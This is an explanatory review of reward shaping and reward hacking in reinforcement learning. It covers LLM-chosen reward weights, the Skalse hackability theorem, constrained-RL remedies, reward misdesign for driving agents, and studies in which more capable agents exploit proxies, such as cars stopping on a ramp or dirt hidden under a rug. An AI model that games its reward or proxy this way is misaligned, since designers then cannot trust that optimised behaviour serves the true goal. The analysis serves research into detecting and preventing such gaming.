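Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues studied changing weights directly in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). Their system closely resembles LLM-ALSO. A small language model turns an instruction such as "avoid collisions" into weights between 0 and 5 on five fixed features, and the system uses the weighted sum as a potential. They trained QMIX teams on foraging, on a small battle from the game StarCraft II, and on Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark. The table shows average success rates over five seeds.

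| Weights during training | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Weights frozen within long phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| New weights blended gradually with the old | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

On Simple Spread, how often the weights changed determined whether the same kind of readable, weighted potential helped the team or ruined its performance. The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the task reward, so they did not simply overwhelm it. Keddouri and colleagues blame several causes, including shaping rewards that no longer cancel. But they changed the weights only between episodes, so the rewards should still have cancelled within each one. The outdated rewards in the buffer and the constantly moving target are more likely explanations, although the experiments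 do not separate their effects.

Updating the weights every episode is far more extreme than LLM-ALSO's two possible changes. In a test closer to LLM-ALSO, they took a Simple Spread team that succeeded 80% of the time, switched it to one of three new sets of weights and trained it for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% in all three cases. They did not continue training a copy with the old weights, so restarting the training could itself have caused the collapse. LLM-ALSO includes a control branch to check for this, and its gate would probably have rejected all three changes.

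Without shaping, QMIX almost never succeeded in this study, yet Papoudakis and colleagues found that it earned 0.96 of the available reward on an 8×8 board where two agents had to load both items together. The failure without shaping may be due more to the study's setup than to the game. If so, the gain from 0.1% to 95% is a poor guide to what shaping usually adds.

### Results with QMIX and MAPPO

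Wu and colleagues compared LLM-ALSO with three alternatives. The first trained without shaping. The second used fixed weights from a set of three prepared in advance: balanced progress, early discovery and collection readiness. The third used weights that a single language model chose after the same initial search as LLM-ALSO, and kept them for the whole run.

The table shows task return averaged over training, so a team that learns early gets a higher figure than one that learns late. A return of 1 means the team collected all the food.

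| Board and algorithm | No shaping | Prepared weights | One model, fixed weights | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 2 agents, 1 item: QMIX | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 1 item: MAPPO | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items: QMIX | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items: MAPPO | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items, limited sight: QMIX | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
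| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 items, limited sight: MAPPO | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10×10, 2 agents, 1 item: QMIX | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 10×10, 2 agents, 1 item: MAPPO | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 15×15, 3 agents, 4 items: QMIX | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 15×15, 3 agents, 4 items: MAPPO | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

LLM-ALSO had the highest average in nine of the ten settings. On the 8×8 boards, every method eventually collected all or nearly all of the food, so the differences there are in speed. Final ability improved most clearly with MAPPO on the largest board, where the best return rose from 0.75 without shaping to 0.98. Wu and colleagues report the spread between random seeds but not the number of seeds, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

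Restricting the reward to the six components did not guarantee an improvement. With QMIX on the 10×10 board, the prepared weights lowered the average return from 0.23 without shaping to 0.20, and the best return from 0.85 to 0.76. Weights chosen by a single model also gave a slightly lower best return than no shaping, at 0.83. LLM-ALSO reached 0.95 with the same components, so poorly chosen or poorly timed weights are enough to cancel the benefit.

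Wu and colleagues also tested whether the split between Critic and Generator matters. On the same board, they had one language model do both jobs while keeping the gate and the two checkpoints. The average return was 0.26, barely above the 0.25 for a single model with fixed weights, but the best return rose from 0.83 to 0.94.

QMIX failed on the largest board with every reward, and its best return with LLM-ALSO was only 0.10. The components probably didn't cause this, since MAPPO did well with the same family, though it also had about five times as many training steps. Papoudakis and colleagues saw a similar gap on a 15×15 board with three agents and five items, where the best returns without shaping were 0.09 for QMIX and 0.77 for MAPPO.

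### The cost of the search, and where the reported run begins

The results table covers only the final training run. LLM-ALSO also needs a diagnostic run, six trial runs for the initial search, and seven branches at each of the two checkpoints. The totals below use the planned budget. The first 800,000 steps of the reported run come from one of the trials, and some later steps come from the two winning branches, so the fourth row includes only the steps not already counted in the rows above.

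| Training steps | Standard budget | MAPPO on the 15×15 board |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic run without shaping | 2.05 million | 10 million |
| Initial search (6 trials of 850,000) | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| Branches (14 of 300,000 or 500,000) | 4.2 million | 7 million |
| Rest of the reported run | 0.65 million | 8.2 million |
| **Total** | **12 million** | **30.3 million** |
| Length of the reported run | 2.05 million | 10 million |

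LLM-ALSO therefore used about six times as many steps as the team without shaping under the standard budget, and about three times as many on the largest board. A reference run that keeps the initial weights adds another 1.25 million or 9.2 million steps. The single model with fixed weights had the same initial search but no branches. Wu and colleagues did not train a team without shaping for the full 12 million steps, so some of the advantage may come from extra computation. More steps might not have been enough on the largest board, though, since the MAPPO team in the earlier study reached 0.77 with 20 million steps on a similar but not identical board.

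The starting point of the reported run also gives LLM-ALSO an advantage unrelated to changing the weights later. Wu and colleagues describe the run as beginning from the team that the initial search selected, after about 800,000 steps. If the averages start there, they leave out the period when a team earns least. On the smallest board, a QMIX team without shaping that earned nothing for the first 800,000 steps and averaged 0.47 overall would have averaged 0.77 over the remaining steps, close to LLM-ALSO's 0.83. If the averages include the first 800,000 steps, those steps come from the one trial selected out of six, whereas the single-model baseline had to start again from scratch with its chosen weights.

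The reference run could have separated the two effects because it starts with the same team and weights as LLM-ALSO and never changes them, but the main results do not include it.

### Was there less reward hacking?

Wu and colleagues write that the component family "reduces unconstrained reward hacking". In a weak sense this is true by design, since a model that can set only weights cannot write the kind of free-form code that rewarded MiniGrid agents for walking in circles. The experiments do not test the stronger claim that agents trained with LLM-ALSO exploit their rewards less often than agents trained with free-form code.

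All the shaped rewards in the comparison come from the same component family. This includes the baseline that Wu and colleagues call single-LLM reward generation, since its language model also chose only a strength, a mode and weights. The comparisons therefore test different ways of choosing weights, not weights against free-form code. Keddouri and colleagues similarly argue for weights over code because code is harder to audit and can include terms that break the potential form, but they did not run a free-form version either.

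Wu and colleagues also do not report how often hacking occurred or how much shaping reward the trained teams collected. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell hacking from poor guidance. When the prepared weights lowered the return on the 10×10 board, the agents may have been exploiting the shaping reward, or they may have followed it to the wrong places.

The results give the claim some indirect support. No fixed reward from the family caused a collapse, and the largest fall in average return compared with no shaping was 0.03. But this could be due to the potential form, which would limit the gains from loops even if the components were unreadable. It could also be due to a low β, to the choice of weights before the main run, or to a game that offers few opportunities for hacking. In LLM-ALSO itself, the gate would have removed many harmful rewards whether or not they came from a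 restricted family.

A direct test would have the same language model write free-form code in some runs and set weights in others, with and without the gate, and would record both the shaping reward and the task return. Hacking would show up as a shaping reward that rises while the task return stays flat or falls. Adding a version that uses the weighted components directly, without the potential form, would show whether the list of components itself helps prevent hacking.

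### The limits of six components

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how much the components can express. Because the weights stay fixed within an episode, LLM-ALSO cannot stop rewarding exploration once the agents have found all the food. Changing the weights at a checkpoint does not help, since every later episode still begins with an unexplored board. A component would have to contain the condition itself, as with the chair-pushing reward.

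The six components are also specific to foraging, and all the experiments use foraging tasks. A new game would need a new list, written by someone who already understands what its agents have to do. Wu and colleagues suggest that later systems could construct the components automatically.

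## Cleaning robots: what the theory of hackability implies for weighted components

A better list of components can remove particular exploits, but no list alone rules out reward hacking. If an agent can vary its behaviour freely, even a small error in the balance of the weights usually makes some hacking possible, according to a theorem from 2022.

### Three rooms to clean

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) introduces the problem with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room works as a component, worth 1 if the robot cleans it and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is a weighted sum. The robot trains on different weights from the ones the owner has in mind.

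| True weights (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy weights | Can a higher proxy reward mean a lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. The attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. The attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone |

The reward function can safely leave out one room here, but not two. Equal weights are a safe approximation unless the kitchen is worth more to the owner than the other two rooms combined.

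These answers are for a robot that either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days. In the first row, cleaning only the bedroom earns 1 under both sets of weights, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day earns an average of 1.5 under the true weights but only 0.5 under the proxy. Switching from the second routine to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy in that row is no longer safe.

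### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse and colleagues define hacking as a relation between two reward functions. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average return of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could adopt, but not on which reward is the proxy. A pair can be unhackable even if one reward gives two policies the same value and the other gives them different values.

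A pair of reward functions is unhackable if both rank every policy in the same order, which makes them equivalent. It is also unhackable if one of them is trivial, but only because a trivial reward gives every policy the same return and so gives the agent nothing to learn.

A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It turns at least one of the true reward's preferences into a tie, but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. For a robot that never varies its routine, the proxy in the third row of the table is a simplification. The one in the first row is not, because it scores the attic and bedroom higher than the attic and kitchen, while the owner values the two pairs equally.

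### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state and the reward depends only on the current step. If the set of available policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on those policies are equivalent on them.

A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set produces another policy in the set. The set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by assuming that training will produce only near-optimal policies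 or only nearly deterministic ones.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different proof, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Neither proof covers continuous environments or agents that see only part of the state, such as those in MiniGrid. A neural network also cannot represent every possible policy. However, PPO adjusts action probabilities by small amounts, so the theorem matches how such agents learn more closely than the all-or-nothing cleaning robot example does.

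### Why different weights disagree

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum with one term for each action in each state. Each term is the reward for that action in that state, multiplied by a count of how often the policy takes it there, with later steps counting for less. The policy and the reward function affect separate factors in each term, the count and the reward respectively.

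For a weighted sum of components, the same calculation is shorter. If T₁ is the discounted total of the first component over an episode, T₂ the total of the second, and so on, the return is

J = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + wₙTₙ.

A cleaning robot's reward function might have two components, dirt removal and quietness. The owner cares about them equally, but the designer has given dirt removal too much weight.

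| Policy | Dirt total | Quiet total | True return (0.5 and 0.5) | Proxy return (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rushed | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

Training that moves the robot from careful to rushed cleaning raises the proxy return by 0.9 and lowers the true return by 0.5. The robot gives up 4 units of quiet to remove 3 more units of dirt, or 1.33 units of quiet per unit of dirt. Such a trade raises the return under the true weights only if the rate is below 1, but it raises the return under the proxy weights at any rate below 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Any trade at a rate between 1 and 2.33 is therefore a hack, because it raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

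On a graph with dirt on one axis and quiet on the other, each policy is a point. Points with the same true return lie on a straight line, and points with the same proxy return lie on another. If the true and proxy rewards weight dirt and quiet in different proportions, the two lines through any point cross, and one of the wedges between them contains points with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than that point. In an open set of policies, each point has others near it in every direction, so some of them fall inside this wedge.

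Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would make the wedge narrower, since the harmful trades would then give up between 1 and 1.22 units of quiet. The wedge disappears only when the proxy weights are in the same proportion as the true ones. Doubling both weights leaves the wedge unchanged because it doubles every return.

There is an exception when the components cannot vary independently. If the robot always loses exactly half a unit of quiet for each unit of dirt it cleans up, the policies' scores on the two components all lie on one line, and many different weightings rank the policies identically.

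### What follows for a list of components

Deleting a term from a reward is the same as setting its weight to zero, so a designer who specifies only a narrow task generally gets a reward that is no safer than a misweighted one. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything people care about, and that the two will always be hackable unless they are equivalent. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a reward with missing features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low under certain economic assumptions.

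A sum of well-understood terms is hackable under the same conditions as an obscure program, because the theorem concerns only how a reward ranks policies. Readability can help a person notice that the weight on noise looks too low, but that person would have to judge how much noise is acceptable per unit of dirt removed, and may never have thought about it.

Potential-based shaping does not make a reward hackable, because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that only three kinds of change to a reward, alone or combined, preserve the full ranking of policies: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

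The effect of wrong weights therefore depends on where they are used. In a reward that the agent trains on directly, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on dirt and quiet make the proxy and true rewards a hackable pair. In a potential that meets the conditions for policy invariance, the same weights change only how the agent learns. Policy invariance protects a component family like the one in LLM-ALSO better than its readable vocabulary does, although the task reward can still be a proxy.

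### Agents with only a few policies

The theorem does not rule out unhackable proxies when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. A preference between two policies must become a tie before it can reverse, and the reward at the first tie is such a proxy.

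*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, every reward ranks them correctly, reverses them or ties them, so no non-trivial proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe.

Simplifications are harder to find. One exists if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line and no two policies have the same true return, but ties in true return can make a simplification impossible. Even without ties, a designer cannot choose freely which distinctions to drop. For one ranking of the four deterministic policies in an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that some reward could tie the worst two policies and keep the rest in order, but none could do the same for the middle two.

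An agent that never randomises has finitely many policies, though usually a huge number. On a grid of 25 cells with four moves in each, there are 4²⁵, or about a quadrillion. The more the policies vary, the fewer safe simplifications of the reward function there are.

The finite case applies better to selecting among trained policies than to training them. When LLM-ALSO compares seven trial branches, it chooses among seven trained teams, and an imperfect score could rank all seven correctly. But the training within each branch still searches a continuous range of policies. The theorem also shows only that some safe proxy exists. That proxy may not be expressible with the listed components or with non-negative weights, and a designer would normally need to know the true ranking to recognise it.

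### How much harm a hackable reward can do

A hackable pair of rewards may never cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even the smallest disagreement between the rewards and includes policies that training would never find. Researchers have more recently studied how large the loss can be and how far an agent can safely optimise.

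In the dirt-and-quiet example, suppose each total can range from 0 to 10. With proxy weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a change that doesn't lower the proxy return can reduce the true return by at most about 2.9 points. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the limit is about 0.9. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. They define a family of distances between rewards that ignore scaling and potential-based shaping, and show that the worst possible loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Getting the weights nearly right is therefore worthwhile, even though it doesn't make the reward unhackable.

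A designer may know the right components but be unsure of the weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address this by training for the worst case. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation r in the situations a reference policy visits. Their algorithm looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable non-negative weights consistent with r.

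They also prove a guarantee for a version that does not assume a list of components:

true gain over the reference policy ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

P is how far the new policy's average proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's, in standard deviations, and D measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits. The gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. The new policy must visit only situations that the reference policy also visits.

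With P = 1, D = 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.46. If the new policy departs further from the reference, so that D = 5, the guarantee shrinks to 0.03. If D stays at 2 but the correlation is 0.4, it is −0.52, so a loss is possible. The same proxy score is therefore weaker evidence of a real gain when the agent had to change its behaviour more to get it.

In simulated traffic and epidemic control, the version that used a list of components had the best worst-case results when the weights were uncertain but the list was fixed. Its results declined, and it lost much of this advantage, when Liu and colleagues judged it on rewards containing components it had not trained with. The version without a list was barely affected.

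Another approach is to stop optimising early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as a proxy is optimised harder, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point, but finding it requires separate evidence about the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving.

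According to results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises, very strong optimisation of a proxy remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. If extreme errors are common enough, further optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

Some errors in a proxy reward even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training that progresses slowly because a mediocre output earns a fairly good true reward. If the proxy wrongly gives this output a low score, training can reach the best output sooner.

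For extremely capable agents, the theory is less encouraging. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the reward carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Six non-negative weights that sum to one, set in steps of 0.01, have about 97 million possible settings, so they carry only about 27 bits. The components also carry information, but the weights cannot make up for much that the components miss. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

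### Limits instead of weights

In a weighted sum, enough of one component can make up for any shortage of another. A constraint sets a limit, such as a quiet total of at least 5, and no amount of dirt removed can make up for breaking it. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to simply maximising a reward. In terms of their theorem, a constraint reduces the set of policies without changing the reward.

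This limit would exclude the rushed policy, whose quiet total is 2. It would still allow a robot to move from 6 units of dirt and 10 of quiet to 9 of dirt and 6 of quiet, which would raise the proxy return from 7.2 to 8.1 but lower the true return from 8 to 7.5. The limit would halve the worst possible loss, from about 2.9 points to 1.4, but the remaining policies could still allow the proxy to be hacked.

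*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason to keep some requirements out of the weighted sum. A single score can steer behaviour in only one direction, however many considerations it combines. A separate constraint gives the learning algorithm a second signal.

Many algorithms enforce a constraint through a penalty whose weight changes during training. *IR³* (2026) proposes this for language models, with a penalty that grows when measured hacking exceeds a ceiling and shrinks when it falls below. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) builds robot tasks entirely from constraints, and the algorithm tunes the balance between them. The designer then has to choose good limits instead of good weights. A limit also controls only the quantity being measured, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out.

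### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a remedy of this kind on a cleaning robot. The robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide the dirt under a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

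Covering dirt takes one action, and the sensor gives the same reading for a covered cell as for a clean one. Osei first confirmed the gap with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, then trained agents on a single layout with episodes of 40 steps. These agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, and received potential-based shaping for approaching dirt or the bin.

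| Policy | Final sensor reading | Units delivered to the bin | Units covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, always covers | 24.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hand-written, always delivers | 23.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Trained on the sensor | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with the remedy | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The remedy adds a penalty of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei multiplied this penalty by a fixed weight λ = 2 and subtracted the result from the increase in the sensor reading. The agent never trained on the true reward.

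The cost measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. Each unit of dirt that raises the sensor reading ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot, so over a whole episode

increase in sensor reading = units delivered + cost.

The total training reward, leaving out shaping and discounting, is therefore

units delivered + (1 − λ) × cost.

With λ = 1, this would equal the true reward. With λ = 2, the robot also loses a point for every unit it hides or fails to deliver.

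Although Osei describes the remedy as constrained reinforcement learning, the agent trained on a weighted sum with fixed weights. The experiment is evidence that adding the right component, with enough weight, can remove an exploit, but it does not test whether a limit works better than a penalty. For later work, Osei proposes a hard cap that would stop the episode or block certain actions once the cost reached K. The number of deliveries could then never fall more than K below the increase in the sensor reading. If K were 0, the two would be equal for every allowed policy, so none could hack the reward.

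The agent still left some dirt undelivered. Osei writes that the final policy had no concealment or abandonment, but lists a total cost of 1 for it. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been carrying dirt at the end. Discounting may explain this. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up dirt. The network's inputs also don't include a clock, so they don't indicate when the penalty is about to arrive.

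Other figures are uncertain too. On this grid, a final reading of 23 means an increase of 3, but Osei lists only 2 for the agent trained on the sensor. The results for both trained agents come from one final run on the layout they trained on.

The penalty may not have been enough on its own. Half of every training batch came from recordings of a hand-written honest policy. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote these recordings, and the agent's results drifted back towards those of the agent trained without the remedy. The agent with the remedy also trained for 800 episodes, while the other trained for 500.

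To calculate the cost, the software must detect when the robot covers dirt, which the cheap sensor cannot do. Osei also designed the environment and knew both exploits before choosing the cost. A designer who didn't know the exploits could choose a limit that is perfectly enforced but restricts the wrong behaviour.

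## Driving and traffic control: readable rewards with the wrong weights

People wrote rewards as weighted sums of named terms long before language models did. Such rewards are common in research on self-driving cars, with terms for speed, collisions, lane position and comfort. In theory, almost any error in the weights makes some hacking possible. Three studies from 2021 to 2023 examined how large the errors were in practice and what effects they had.

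### Nineteen papers on driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents with reinforcement learning and examined ten closely. Nearly all of the ten reward functions were sums of named terms. The review applied eight "sanity checks", most of which can be done without training an agent.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result |
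|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A bad trip with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked | None of 9 was as strict as a drunk teenager's record |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | One mild case |
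| Missing terms | Outcomes that the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details such as the time limit | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing one of the first four checks means that the reward is faulty. The other four are only warnings.

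The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the centre of the lane. Staying centred in one lane is usually a good habit, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or any discussion of policy invariance.

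The preference check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Most of the reward functions failed because small amounts of reward for driving added up, as they did for the MiniGrid agent that walked in circles. One reward function gave a car about 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at 5 metres per second and subtracted 10 for a collision, so a crash cancelled out about a fifth of a second of driving.

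The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, the most severe collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ended the trip, so the car could not earn points for the rest of the route. But a car that crashed after 500 metres still had a total reward of about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

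### One crash every 110 metres

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For those two, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes the reward would allow.

One of the reward functions, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that took 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds and no discounting.

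| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Waits until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1.0 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Trying to cross is worth exactly as much as waiting when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five safe crossings for every crash. Counting the half-crossing before each crash, the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per collision. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that has a higher return than one that refuses to move.

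The strictest of the nine rewards required only about 1 kilometre of driving per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require driving as safe as theirs. These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close the gap.

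The acceptable crash rate also depends on numbers outside the reward. The same intersection paper used a time limit of 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. Waiting then loses the car 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the acceptable rate more than doubles, to one crash every 47 metres, even though the weights are the same.

A practical reason to keep collision penalties small is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or using a separate shaping term that reduces the collision penalty at first and gradually restores it in full. They did not test either idea.

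A safe trip had a higher return than a crash under all nine rewards, so the checks also don't show that any car would crash on purpose. Most of what Knox and colleagues documented is misspecification, not reward hacking. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the published work, perhaps because the designers had noticed the worst ones and adjusted the weights. The clearest case was a racing agent that stayed near the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

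Driving researchers still use many of the same terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading, steering smoothness and braking among the common ones in work with CARLA. But Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that PPO failed to optimise a popular summed reward when it learned from larger batches of data. Their replacement rewards progress along the route, and an infraction either ends the episode or multiplies the progress reward by a factor below one. Progress on a long enough route can outweigh a fixed penalty, but a multiplier removes the same share of the reward on a route of any length.

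The resulting driver scored far higher on a CARLA benchmark than other reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards. Some of the lead may come from larger batches, which the simpler reward made usable. Every part of the new reward is still readable, so the improvement came from changing the terms and how they combine.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Knox and colleagues analysed rewards without training agents on them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on faulty rewards. They chose a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and wrote nine faulty proxies in total. The tasks were controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

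The proxies had three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong measure represents the same idea with a different quantity, such as using average speed for congestion. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in too few places, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes traffic jams onto local streets.

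| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No |
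| Pandemic | No political cost | Measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Measure | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes, but not abruptly |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, while a wrong measure or scope caused harm in four of five. This looks encouraging for component families, where the designer can get only the weights wrong. But Pan and colleagues chose the size of each error themselves, and nine cases is a very small sample.

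The count also depends on how the cases are classified. The proxy that omits political cost in effect gives it a weight of zero, so that case could count as misweighting. The misweighted Riverraid proxy has a "No" in the table, but its true reward fell when agents trained for longer. If the first case is counted as misweighting and the second as harmful, wrong weights did harm in three cases out of five.

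A component family can also contain the other two faults, for instance if a component called "traffic flow" measures average speed.

### The car that would not merge

A sensible measure such as average speed can fail as a proxy for commute time. In one traffic task, some cars have to join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls only a few vehicles. The true reward favours short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

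Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If that car merges, all 20 travel at 23 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 25, which raises the average speed to (19 × 25 + 0) ÷ 20, or 23.75.

Average travel time, by contrast, is lower if the car merges. Each driver then takes about 43 seconds to cover one kilometre. If the car waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other drivers take 40 seconds each, but the average for all 20 is at least 68 seconds. The results differ because a stopped car's speed counts as zero however long it waits, while its travel time keeps growing.

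In the experiments, agents with small neural networks merged and slowed highway traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and they found phase transitions for four of the nine proxies. Depending on the task, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

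In the pandemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But people would have faced strict rules while few were visibly ill, and the proxy left out the political damage from that.

Other increases in ability could have a similar effect. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More accurate infection testing slightly lowered the true reward in the pandemic task. But greater ability did not always cause hacking. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive with little shooting also got higher game scores, because they flew past more checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, and no choice of weights would have prevented this.

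These results weaken the case for relying on short trials with small agents, because the trend among small networks may not predict the change. A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards also does not rule out exploitation, since nearly every proxy had one, including several that agents exploited. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start.

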